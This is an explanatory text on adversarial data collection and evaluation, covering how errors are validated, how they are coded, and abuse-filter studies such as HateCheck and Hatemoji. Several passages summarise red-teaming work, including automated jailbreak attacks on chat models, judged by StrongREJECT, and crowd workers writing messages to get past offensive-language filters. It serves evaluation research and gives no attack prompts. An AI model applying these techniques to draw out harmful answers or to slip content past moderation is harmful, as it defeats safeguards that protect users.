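Language models prompted to reason step by step passed Omar and colleagues' test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when the researchers counted a pass with any of up to five prompting methods, but trying several methods also gives a poor model more chances to pass by luck. No model passed on the Measuring-Hate-Speech dataset. On the chatbot-safety conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the human annotators. Only one of the four also passed within each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

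About 100 examples were often enough for a verdict, which makes the test affordable. But when human agreement is below 0.1, a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect errors that the model shares with people. One Adversarial NLI statement is that the film *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old", because there are versions from 1978 and 2004. Both validators judged that the statement followed from the passage. That label was correct in 2019 and is now wrong, but a language model that copied the validators would still be scored as correct.

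An organiser must also run the test on apparent errors, because a language model may label typical examples well but fail on ones that people wrote to confuse a similar model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large the drop in performance can be. The researchers used several methods, most of them automated, to provoke four chat models into answering harmful requests, and collected the answers that StrongREJECT, an automated judge, classified as harmful. People then rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

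The printed results contain a mistake that changes their meaning. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers ("78%") and 5,205 harmless ones ("22%"), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 answers, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts look right, because the paper also reports that the number of answers falls with each step up the scale. Levels 3 to 5 could then hold at most 60% of the answers, which rules out 78%. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it called harmful.

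This is the same effect as in the formula, with the automated judge in the writer's place. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, it will count about ten successes in 10,000 attempts, even if the chat model never gave a harmful answer.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Every harmless answer in the set had already fooled StrongREJECT, and easy refusals were mostly missing, so this would be an unfair estimate of how the judges do on ordinary answers. It is relevant to adversarial collection, though, because validators there also see only disputed cases. The researchers reviewed 90 of the ratings they had bought from outside workers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was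 harmful, so errors in the human ratings cannot explain the result. A different definition of harm may explain part of it, because the human raters counted instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The table of voting rules assumes that validators make independent mistakes, but these judges tended to make the same ones.

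A language model can still save money by deciding which examples need more human votes. An organiser might ask one person to check each apparent error, and add two more if that person or the language model disagrees with the writer. The saving would be smallest against a strong opponent, because most of its apparent errors are disputed. The language model should come from a different family than the opponent, so that the two make fewer of the same mistakes.

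## Working out what the examples say about the model

Once validators have confirmed a few hundred errors, the organisers will want to say what the model is bad at. The obvious method is to sort the errors into types and name the most common one. But the writers chose what to try, so a type may be common only because many of them thought of it. A claim about the model takes more work:

1. Code the errors, tagging each one with whatever a reader has to do to get it right.
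2. Code examples that people wrote about the same material without an opponent, and compare the shares.
3. State a hypothesis about one feature, specific enough to turn out wrong.
4. Write fresh cases in matched pairs, one with the feature and one without it, and otherwise as alike as possible.
5. Run the model on every pair and compare its error rates with and without the feature.

Most of the studies described below stop after the first or second step, so they offer good hypotheses and few tested weaknesses.

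### An invented example

Suppose a company has a classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Writers submit 1,000 reviews meant to fool it, and validators confirm 215 errors. The company also has people label 10,000 ordinary reviews. The numbers here are invented.

| Type of review | Tries by writers | Verified errors | Failure rate | Ordinary reviews of this type | Failure rate on these | Errors on these |
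|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 600 | 120 | 20% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Negation ("not bad at all") | 300 | 45 | 15% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Comparison with another restaurant | 100 | 50 | 50% | 200 | 30% | 60 |

Sarcasm accounts for 56% of the verified errors, but only because writers tried it most often. The classifier fails two and a half times as often on comparisons as on sarcasm, but few writers tried comparisons. The company's users would mostly see errors on negation, because negation is common in ordinary reviews.

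An organiser who keeps only the examples that fooled the model can count the verified errors of each type but can't calculate how often the model fails on that type. That also requires keeping the writers' failed attempts and sorting a random sample of them by type. The resulting rates still depend on the writers, who may have been more skilful or more persistent with some types than with others. Only a random sample of ordinary reviews can show the model's error rate in use.

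### Matched cases

The company now suspects that the classifier mistakes praise of another restaurant for praise of the one under review. To test this, the company writes 100 pairs of negative reviews, such as "The soup was cold, and the place next door does a wonderful one" and "The soup was cold, and the place next door does one too." The dishes, complaints and wording vary from pair to pair.

The classifier gets 45 reviews wrong with the praise and 8 without it. It fails on both versions in 5 pairs, only on the version with praise in 40, and only on the version without it in 3. If the praise made no difference, the 43 pairs with exactly one failure should split about evenly, so a 40 to 3 split is almost certainly not luck. The difference in error rates is 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26 to 48.

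Even so, the word "wonderful" might be enough to cause the errors by itself. A third version without a comparison can be used to test this, such as "The soup was cold, and I'd been having a wonderful day." If the classifier fails about as often on sentences like this, it has a problem with stray positive words, and retraining it on comparisons would fix only part of that.

The people who write the pairs shouldn't see the classifier's output, or they will be tempted to keep the pairs that fool it and rewrite the rest, which would make the set another adversarial collection with the same bias as the first. Validators should check both versions of each pair, and the organisers should settle the number of pairs and the analysis before running the classifier. They should also report every feature they tested, because if they test twenty features at the 5% significance level and none of them affects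 the classifier, about one will still look like a weakness on average.

### Coding the errors in Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues had a linguist code 500 verified errors from each round of Adversarial NLI. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022) refined the coding scheme in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* and coded all 3,200 development examples, including the original 1,500. The table gives the share of examples with each type of inference in rounds one, two and three. The shares add up to more than 100% because an example can have several types.

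| Type of inference | Nie and colleagues (500 per round) | Williams and colleagues (all 3,200) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical: dates, ages, counting | 38%, 32%, 10% | 40.8%, 38.5%, 20.3% |
| Reference: who or what a name or pronoun refers to | 13%, 20%, 18% | 24.5%, 29.4%, 27.5% |
| Standard: negation, conjunctions, comparatives, cause and effect | 18%, 21%, 27% | 31.4%, 41.2%, 50.2% |
| Lexical: synonyms and antonyms | 13%, 21%, 27% | counted under standard |
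| Tricky: wordplay, rearranged sentences, implied meaning | 22%, 20%, 27% | 29.5%, 29.1%, 25.6% |
| Outside knowledge and reasoning | 53%, 59%, 63% | 58.4%, 62.7%, 63.9% |

For the third round, the text of Nie and colleagues' paper gives 17% for numerical reasoning and 31% for lexical inference, but its table gives different figures. The table's averages are consistent with 10% for numerical reasoning and with the text's 31% for lexical inference.

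Numerical examples became much rarer in the third round on either count. The breakdown by source from Williams and colleagues suggests that this happened because the round introduced new kinds of passage. Numerical inference appears in 39.7% of the examples about Wikipedia passages, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to instructions and 3.5% for fiction. The opening lines of Wikipedia articles contain many more dates than most stories do. Williams and colleagues had expected a pattern like this for a different reason, because they thought the model would learn to handle numbers from the earlier rounds and writers would move on to other tricks.

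The Wikipedia figure seems to pool all three rounds. If so, the rates for the first two rounds imply that about 40% of the third round's 200 Wikipedia examples were numerical, which is no lower than in those rounds. The change in passages could therefore explain the whole drop.

The opponents may still have learned something about numbers. One error type's share depends on how common the other types are, so it helps to multiply each share by the verified fooling rate. On Wikipedia passages, the opponents made about 7.5 numerical errors per 100 submissions in the first round, 3.1 in the second and 2.8 in the third. Numerical errors became rarer at about the same pace as errors in general, so their share stayed level. The share of lexical inference errors doubled in Nie and colleagues' table because other errors became rarer, while the number of lexical errors per 100 submissions barely changed,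 from 2.4 in the first round to 2.3 in the third.

A separate test gives better evidence about how the models handle numbers. Nie and colleagues ran their models on a published set of "stress tests", each built around one suspected weakness. RoBERTa scored 62.1% on the numerical test when trained on ordinary NLI data and FEVER, and 80.6% when Adversarial NLI was added. Its score barely changed on negation, from 61.9% to 62.2%, and fell slightly on misleading word overlap, from 67.9% to 67.4%. The researchers list negation and word overlap among the tests where their data appeared particularly useful, but RoBERTa already beat the earlier published models on both without that data. The stress tests are not matched pairs, and the 80.6% came from a model trained on all three rounds, which no writer ever tried to fool. But the tests do measure error rates on cases that were not selected for having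 fooled these models.

### How far to trust the tags

Williams and colleagues' scheme has 40 tags in up to four levels. The "numerical" tag, for example, is divided into types such as cardinal numbers, ordinals and counting. Three researchers separately read examples from the first round, then merged their lists of tags. The coder applied a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the right label, so a date in the passage didn't make an example numerical unless the label depended on it. This rule is worth copying, because without it the share of examples with each tag mostly reflects what the passages contain.

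It also makes coding slow. One linguist spent several hundred hours on the 3,200 examples. A second took about 35 hours to recode 300 of them, or about seven minutes each. At that rate, one person would need about 58 hours to code 500 errors.

The two coders agreed on 72% of decisions about broad types and 91% about narrow ones. Williams and colleagues compare both figures with a chance level of 50%, but that level is right only for a tag that applies to half of the examples. If two coders each give a rare tag to 5% of examples at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time, because they nearly always agree that it doesn't apply. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of reliable coding. For a broad type that applies to 30% of examples, chance agreement is 58%, so 72% is a modest result. An organiser should report Krippendorff's alpha or a similar measure for each tag, and be wary of small changes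 in any type that coders often disagree about.

### Which types were hardest for which models

Williams and colleagues also tested five newer models, all trained on ordinary NLI data, FEVER and Adversarial NLI. The scores below are the average probability that each model gave to the correct label, so a lower score means a harder type.

| Model | Numerical | Standard | Reference | Tricky | Outside knowledge and reasoning |
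|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| BART-Large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| XLNet-Large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The paper says tricky inferences were hardest for all models, but among these five, its table supports that only for ALBERT. Reference was hardest for RoBERTa, BART and XLNet, and outside knowledge was hardest for ELECTRA, though several of the gaps are only 0.01. The clearest difference in the table is ALBERT's weakness on tricky examples. It was the best model on every other type, but XLNet beat it on these, mainly on rearranged sentences and implied meaning.

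All five models did best on numerical examples, even though these had been among the most common errors in the first two rounds. This may be because writers had used numbers so often in the data the models were trained on. Williams and colleagues point out that a type can be hard because it is rare in the training data or because it is difficult in itself, and they couldn't distinguish the two without tags for the training data. The best candidates for real difficulty are narrow types that were common but on which the models still did poorly: everyday facts, pronouns and other references, negation, and changes in sentence structure. The models also did poorly on counting, idioms and implied meaning, but these were rare enough that a shortage of examples might be the reason.

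The difficulty of a type also varied with the source of the text. ALBERT gave the correct label an average probability of 0.71 on reference examples from how-to instructions and 0.50 on those from fiction. These averages come from about 29 and 42 examples, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, tracking "she" through a story is plausibly harder than tracking "the dough" through a recipe. Anyone who claims that a model is "bad at reference" should therefore say which kind of text they mean.

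The models' outputs correlated more strongly with one another (0.54 to 0.65) than with the correct labels (0.36 to 0.47). The examples were selected for fooling earlier models of the same general kind, which would lower the correlation with the correct labels. Still, the types of example that are hard for a particular model may matter less than the failures it shares with other models of its generation.

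### Comparing with questions written without an opponent

Adversarial NLI did not code ordinary examples in the same way, so it is hard to say whether 40% is a lot of numerical reasoning for Wikipedia. For Beat the AI, Bartolo and colleagues coded 100 questions from each of their three adversarial sets and, for comparison, 100 from SQuAD, giving each question up to three of 13 labels. They had collected the adversarial questions using SQuAD's protocol, except that they added a model for the question writers to beat and an instruction that each question should have only one answer in the passage.

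In SQuAD, 57% of the questions had an answer that the passage stated in nearly the same words, compared with 8% of the questions written to beat BiDAF, the weakest model. Writers turned to paraphrase, outside knowledge and questions that require combining several facts, and they used the last two more against stronger models. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 against BiDAF and 2.0 against RoBERTa. Answers that were dates, names or numbers also became less common. Bartolo and colleagues take this as a sign of how good the models were at matching a question to the right type of answer. For example, a "when" question about a passage with only one date is easy to get right without reading closely.

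Comparison questions, such as which of two cities is larger, made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF, 1% of those against BERT and 3% of those against RoBERTa. Each sample had 100 questions, so the difference between 1% and 3% is not meaningful, but the difference between 11% and 1% is probably real. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that BiDAF was worse at comparisons than the other two models, and they check this on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset in which 60% of the sampled questions involve comparison. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, BiDAF scored 8.6 F1 on DROP, BERT 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4.

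BiDAF was a weaker model overall, so its last place is unsurprising. But its score on DROP was about a sixth of its score on ordinary SQuAD questions, while RoBERTa's was nearly half, so BiDAF lost more than its general weakness would predict. Other differences between DROP and SQuAD could account for this. A better test would use matched questions about the same passage, such as "Which city is larger, Leeds or York?" and "Which city has 500,000 people?" for a passage that gives both populations.

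### Questions about photographs

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) applied the method to photographs in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*. Workers on Mechanical Turk asked questions about a photograph until the model, which had won a 2020 competition, gave a wrong answer. They asked 75,669 questions and reported 33,074 errors, of which validators confirmed 28,522.

The comparison set was VQA v2, a standard dataset of questions about photographs. Its question writers were told to ask something that a smart robot probably couldn't answer, but that robot was imaginary, and facing a real model changed what people asked.

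| Kind of question | VQA v2 | Errors by the real opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38.4% | 17.9% |
| Number | 12.3% | 41.9% |
| Other | 49.3% | 40.2% |

(Both columns describe the test sets.)

The writers almost certainly tried a different mix of questions from VQA v2's writers, because a worker who sees the model miscount the chairs in one photograph will ask it to count the windows in the next. If the mix had been the same, these shares would mean that the model failed about seven times as often on number questions as on yes-or-no questions. The 42,595 questions for which writers claimed no error could show how much of the increase came from workers repeating the kinds of question that had worked, but Sheng and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind.

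The shares also varied within the project. Number questions made up 41.9% of the test set but 31.8% of the smaller development set. Each set had thousands of questions, so the gap is far too large to be chance, and the photographs, the writers or something else must have differed. An organiser who had collected only one set would not have known that the share could vary by ten points.

Scores by question type are also hard to interpret. On yes-or-no questions, VisualBERT, one of the better models, scored 55.5%. Always answering "no" would have scored 62.3%, and a version of BERT that was given the question but not the photograph scored 67.6%. The way the examples were selected explains at least part of VisualBERT's poor score. Every question had fooled the opponent, and when a yes-or-no question fools one model, another trained on the same data will often give the same wrong answer. The result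 doesn't mean that these models would answer questions about ordinary photographs better without the image as input.

Sheng and colleagues suspect six causes for the failures: inability to read text, inability to count, habits learned from VQA v2, missing outside knowledge, rare concepts, and a weak connection between words and image. They have the most evidence for reading. For 15.4% of the development questions, an automatic text reader could find the answer written in the photograph, for example on a shop sign. M4C, a model designed to use such text, scored 33.5%, compared with 28.7% for the best model without that ability, even though M4C did worse than that model on VQA v2. M4C differs from the other models in other ways too, so a cleaner test would be to run it with its text reader turned off. To test counting, the organisers could photograph the same shelf with two bottles and then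 with seven.

### Causes that people guess from a picture

In the CATS4ML contest, the coders had to explain a model's failure by looking at an image. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, analysed 10,668 unique entries, each pairing an image with one of 23 labels. They ran the entries through six image classifiers Google developed between 2015 and 2022. Two researchers drew up a list of reasons for error from about 2,000 entries, and 56 paid annotators then applied it to a larger set. The table covers entries with a clear correct answer on which at least one classifier failed. It counts a reason if at least a quarter of an entry's annotators chose it.

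| Reason for the error | All 4,671 entries | The 710 that fooled all six classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual depiction of the object | 38% | 33% |
| Misleading background | 28% | 30% |
| Resemblance to something else, such as a bat to a bird | 23% | 55% |

Resemblance was the most frequent reason only among the entries that fooled all six classifiers, though the paper's text calls it the most frequent without that qualification. Among entries that fooled exactly two, 59% had an unusual depiction and 15% a resemblance. Among those that fooled just one, annotators seldom agreed on any reason. Which weakness appears most common therefore depends on which errors the organisers code. A classifier's own errors are more useful for repairing it, while the entries that fooled all six are more useful for studying weaknesses of the technology.

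"Bird" accounts for 26% of the entries, but that alone doesn't show that image classifiers have trouble with birds. Parrish and colleagues suggest that contestants submitted so many because the collection contained many birds, because birds were easy to browse for, and because contestants knew how many forms a bird can take. Only ten people entered the contest, and they averaged more than a thousand entries each, so one person's search habits could have added hundreds of examples of a type. It is good practice to report how many people found each type as well as how many examples there are.

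Google had asked for images that people could interpret reliably. But in 38.5% of the entries, including more than half of the bird entries, neither "yes" nor "no" got two-thirds of the annotators' votes. The disputed bird images included paintings, team mascots and a roast chicken. A classifier that doesn't label a roast chicken a bird isn't clearly wrong, so Parrish and colleagues were right to exclude such entries when they counted how many classifiers each image fooled.

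The coded reasons are guesses about what happened inside the classifier. An annotator can see that a bird is standing in a kitchen, but not that the kitchen caused the error. The annotators also knew they were judging a machine's answer, and agreement in this task was poor, with an alpha of 0.20. Pasting the same bird into pictures of a kitchen, a plain wall and a tree would test the guess. If the classifier recognised the bird against the wall and the tree but not in the kitchen, the background would be the cause.

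### Whether old weaknesses persist

The models in these studies date from 2015 to 2022, so the counts don't establish what a current language model gets wrong. They are best used as hypotheses. Negation, reference, counting and implied meaning each caused errors in more than one of these models, so an organiser could sensibly test them first. The M-GATE results described earlier suggest that grammar may also be worth testing, though spotting grammatical errors is a different task from drawing inferences from a passage.

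Matched pairs work well for tracking a weakness over time because they don't depend on what a new group of writers happens to try. An organiser can run the same pairs on each new model and compare the error rates. But models may eventually train on any pairs that become public, and then do well on them without having overcome the weakness. Keeping half of the pairs private, and writing some new ones in the same way for each model, would help to detect this.

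## A worked case on abusive-language classifiers

Retraining an abuse filter to let through fewer hateful messages may make it block more harmless ones. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers ran several adversarial collections against such filters and published enough detail to track both kinds of error from the first attack to the retrained model.

### Builders, breakers and fixers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) wanted a filter that would hold up against people trying to get offensive messages past it. They borrowed the idea from the Build It Break It contests, but built and fixed the filter themselves and hired crowd workers to break it.

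As builders, the researchers trained a BERT classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. The workers acting as breakers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier labelled safe. A message counted as offensive if it was unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points per game, with two tries at each point. The points had no cash value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. Half the time, workers were given a topic, such as commuting or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

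After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers fixed the classifier by retraining it on the Wikipedia comments and the attacks, then gave it back to the breakers. They did this three times. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

The fooling rate fell from 74% of messages in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third. These rates count apparent errors, because the paper doesn't describe validators voting on the offensive messages. The original classifier also labelled every message, which provides the parallel comparison recommended earlier for dynamic opponents. In the third round, the original passed 83% of the messages, while the retrained classifier passed 19%. The writers had not become worse at beating the original, so the fall in the fooling rate reflects a stronger classifier.

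### How the attacks differed from ordinary abuse

Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no model to beat. Of these, 18.2% contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the first round's attacks and 1.2% of the third's. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of these 3,000 messages and 9.8% of the third round's attacks.

The researchers then had people read 100 ordinary messages and 100 first-round attacks without knowing which were which. The readers classed 60 of the ordinary messages as bullying, but only 28 of the attacks. More of the attacks used figurative language (19 versus 11) or depended on knowledge of the world (14 versus 8), though with samples this small, those two differences could be due to chance.

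In a fourth collection, workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to continue it with something offensive. One person in a conversation had mentioned a love of reading, and the worker's reply implied that this meant reading menus. A classifier that sees only the reply has little to object to. Workers averaged 2.9 points out of 5 against the best retrained classifier, up from 1.6 in the third round, and their messages were shorter. (The paper also reports that 77% of these messages fooled both classifiers. With two tries per point, that would give an average of about 4.7, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

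Giving BERT the conversation as well as the reply raised its F1 on this task from 56.8 to 60.5. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches with the share of the messages it flags that are actually offensive. The gain was larger, from 59.0 to 66.4, in a version of BERT that marked which part of the input was the reply. A simpler model that averages the words in a text fell from 37.1 to 23.6 when given the conversation, probably because it was too simple to use the context.

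### What retraining gained and what it cost

The researchers held back 100 attacks from each round for testing. The final retrained classifier caught 86 from the first round, 59 from the second and 50 from the third. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages caught 58, 20 and 8. The comparison is fair because neither classifier had served as an opponent during the three rounds. The results strongly favour training on adversarial data to stop this kind of attack.

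The results on the original Wikipedia test are less favourable. The table gives the published scores as errors per 1,000 offensive comments.

| Classifier | Offensive comments passed | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 185 | 141 |
| After round 1 | 157 | 230 |
| After round 2 | 146 | 311 |
| After round 3 | 139 | 346 |
| Trained on ordinary messages instead | 180 | 178 |

Three rounds of attacks helped the classifier catch 46 more offensive comments per 1,000 but also led to 205 more false alarms. The design made the extra false alarms likely, because nobody was looking for harmless messages that the classifier would block. Breakers could submit only offensive messages, and the safe messages added to the training data came from small talk between strangers.

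The researchers also set each retrained classifier's threshold to do well on the attacks. A threshold chosen for Wikipedia comments might have avoided some of the false alarms but would probably have let more attacks through.

### Four rounds with trained writers

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) let writers try to fool the model with either hateful text that it might allow or harmless text that it might block. The final dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

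The researchers hired 20 people, trained them and paid them £16 an hour. Keeping the team small made it easier to supervise the work and look after the writers' welfare, but each writer's habits could influence the data more. A model scored lower when tested on writers whose work it had not trained on, so the researchers took about half of each test set from such writers.

The writers first tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. The researchers retrained the model after each round and changed the writers' instructions as they went.

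| Round | What the writers did | Fooling rate (verified) | Harmless text blocked | Hateful text passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented freely | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of 22 likely weaknesses | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | Adapted real hate found online | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | Did the same, each for an assigned target group | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the last two columns when it discusses the first round, but only this order fits the overall rate. Kiela and colleagues gave 43.9% for the whole dataset, whereas these rates average 36.6%, so the two papers must have counted differently.)

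The first retraining reduced errors on both hateful and harmless text. After that, all of the improvement was on harmless text, and the model missed slightly more hateful text in the fourth round than in the second.

The labels for type of hate help explain this. From the second round on, writers marked each hateful entry as one of five types. The model missed 18.2% of threats, 24.8% of comparisons of people to vermin or disease, and 28.3% of open insults. It missed 46.4% of what the researchers call animosity, which is hate that the reader has to infer, as in mockery. It most often missed praise of hateful people, groups or events (55.4%), but there were only 207 such entries.

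Animosity grew from 15% of the hateful entries in the second round to 29% in the fourth. If the fourth round had contained the second round's mix of types, the model would have missed 28.8% of the hateful entries, close to the 29.7% it missed in the second round. So with the mix held fixed, the model did not get worse at detecting hateful entries, but it did not clearly improve either. The writers had more experience and more realistic material by the fourth round, which would hide some improvement in the model.

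More realistic entries were also harder to label. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, partly because people disagree more about animosity.

In the second round, some writers produced strings of near-identical sentences that differed only in the group they named, partly to raise their success rate, and the researchers banned this. Other writers produced unrealistic text to fit the weakness they had been assigned. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how hate speech changes over time, warns that training on successive adversarial rounds increases the risk of unrealistic data.

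### Edits that flip the label

Half of the entries in rounds two to four were *matched edits*. Once an entry had its label, an annotator changed it as little as possible to make the opposite label correct. For example, a hateful entry becomes harmless if the annotator adds "not" to a claim that a religious group threatens the country, aims a complaint at the local council instead of an ethnic group, or quotes an insult to condemn it.

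The previous section used matched pairs to measure a weakness, but here they served as training data. If the same group and most of the same words appear under both labels, a model cannot do well by treating the group's name as a sign of hate. The annotators did not see the model's output while they edited. At least one other person checked each edit, but 18 edits that failed to change the label still ended up in the dataset.

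To see what the model had learned, Vidgen and colleagues used a separate test described in *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then built 29 small tests, each for one skill. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as one expressing love for immigrants instead of hatred. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The finished test has 3,728 sentences about seven groups.

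HateCheck exposed a bias that overall accuracy can hide. When Röttger and colleagues tested Google's Perspective, a widely used moderation service, in December 2020, it classified 77% of the test sentences correctly. It caught 90% of the hateful sentences but also flagged 52% of the harmless ones as hateful. It got only 4% right among sentences that deny a hateful idea, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial service, had the opposite problem and missed 91% of the hateful sentences. Two BERT models trained on standard datasets scored 63% and 60% overall, below the 69% that a program would get by calling everything hateful.

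In Learning from the Worst, the first model people attacked scored 60% on HateCheck, and the fourth scored 95%. The second model, retrained on the first round's attacks, got 91% of hateful sentences right but only 67% of harmless ones. The first model had done better on harmless sentences, so given its overall score of 60%, it must have caught fewer than about 57% of the hateful ones. The first round had taught the model to flag more sentences, as Dinan and colleagues' attacks had. The data from that round was 65% hateful and had no matched edits. The fourth model, trained on two further rounds that included edits, got 95% of hateful sentences and 93% of harmless ones right.

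Results on the researchers' own test sets also suggest that most of the improvement came from the second round's data. On text from the fourth round, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels was 60.9 for the second opponent, 74.8 for the third and 76.0 for the fourth. A model trained only on the second round's data, about 8,000 entries, scored 74.9.

The second round introduced the edits, the list of weaknesses and an even balance of labels together. Vidgen and colleagues did not train separate models with and without the edits, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. They also warn that the list covers many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck. They found only 21 matches between their dataset and the test, ignoring capitals and punctuation, but the writers had worked on many of the kinds of problem it covers, so the 95% probably overstates how well the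 model would handle unfamiliar ones.

### Measuring a weakness with emoji, then attacking it

Training on text left the model poor at detecting hate expressed partly in emoji. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured this weakness before asking anyone to attack the model. They wrote a test of 3,930 short statements in which an emoji replaces a word, changes the tone of a sentence or disguises part of it. Each group of statements has matching edits, including versions with the emoji removed or put into words.

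A model trained on the data from Learning from the Worst caught 33% of hateful statements in which an emoji stood in for the name of a group, 66 percentage points less than when words named the group. Perspective caught 14% of the same statements. An organiser with these results knows to ask writers for hateful statements that use emoji in place of group names.

Ten trained annotators, none of whom had worked on the test, then attacked the model for three weeks, with retraining after each week. They produced 5,912 entries. Half were matched edits, and half of all entries were hateful. In the first week, more than 60% of the original entries fooled the model. That rate fell by 24 percentage points in the second week and by one more in the third. Validation removed fewer than 1% of the original entries, so the apparent and verified rates should be close.

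By the third week, simple substitutions no longer worked well, and writers had turned to irony and mockery. Animosity rose from 7% to 28% of hateful entries, much as it had in Learning from the Worst.

| Errors | Before | After week 1 | After week 2 | After week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji test, hateful text passed | 23.0% | 9.5% | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Emoji test, harmless text blocked | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 18.0% |
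| Emoji test, versions without emoji | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Learning from the Worst test sets | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| HateCheck | 4.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first week's data, about 1,600 training entries, and most of it was in hateful text. Adding the second week's data reduced false alarms but made the model miss more hateful text, and adding the third week's did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

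They conclude that the model kept its performance on text without emoji. The last two rows support this. The third row suggests a small loss, about 14 more errors among 588 statements, though this too could be chance. A larger problem existed before the emoji rounds and remained after them. After the first week's retraining, the model still blocked 55% of neutral remarks about a person's identity, such as "My new manager is a woman", while Perspective blocked 65%. HateCheck also includes neutral statements about groups, but the model's high overall score there did not reveal a failure this large.

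### Moderation models since 2025

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran three widely used moderation systems on HateCheck in April and May 2025. They were promoting their own competing system, but OpenAI's service beat it on this test, so there is little sign that they favoured it. The table shows their results alongside two earlier ones.

| System | Hateful text passed | Harmless text blocked |
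|---|---|---|
| Perspective, attacks on identity, 2020 | 10.5% | 51.8% |
| Learning from the Worst, fourth opponent | 5% | 7% |
| Perspective, attacks on identity, 2025 | 18.8% | 21.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, hate only, 2025 | 19.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, all categories, 2025 | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI moderation, hate only, 2025 | 0% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI moderation, all categories, 2025 | 0% | 35.5% |

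OpenAI's service showed almost none of the 2020 weaknesses on this test if the user counted only its hate categories. If the user counted every category, it blocked 413 of the 1,165 harmless sentences. Some of those decisions may be correct under OpenAI's rules, because HateCheck counts a threat against an individual as harmless if it has nothing to do with a protected group. But only 192 of the harmless sentences abuse anyone or anything, so the service must have blocked at least 221 for some other reason.

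Perspective blocked far fewer harmless sentences in 2025 than in 2020, but it passed nearly twice as many hateful ones. Its owner has since announced its retirement, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses. Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta, rarely blocked harmless text but missed about a fifth of the hateful text when it checked only for hate.

Results for the same service vary with the settings. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports the best F1 on HateCheck for its own model, 0.85, and a lower score for OpenAI's service. Willats and colleagues report 0.996 for OpenAI, but they counted only hate categories and calculated F1 for the hateful label alone. If they had counted all categories and averaged F1 over both labels, their figure would be about 0.86. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides no single threshold for turning its scores into labels, so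 each user has to choose one. Anyone who reports a moderation model's accuracy should also report the categories, the threshold and both error rates.

Willats and colleagues also put three new targets into HateCheck's sentences: homeless people, Trump voters and furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters. Counting hate alone, OpenAI's service got 89% of these sentences right, Llama Guard 43% and Perspective 29%. A program that labelled every sentence harmless would get 23%. Whether these groups deserve protection is a policy question, so a low score may reflect a system's rules as well as its ability. But a company whose rules protect homeless people would need to test a filter on sentences about them before buying it, because tests on HateCheck's original seven groups would not reveal the gap.

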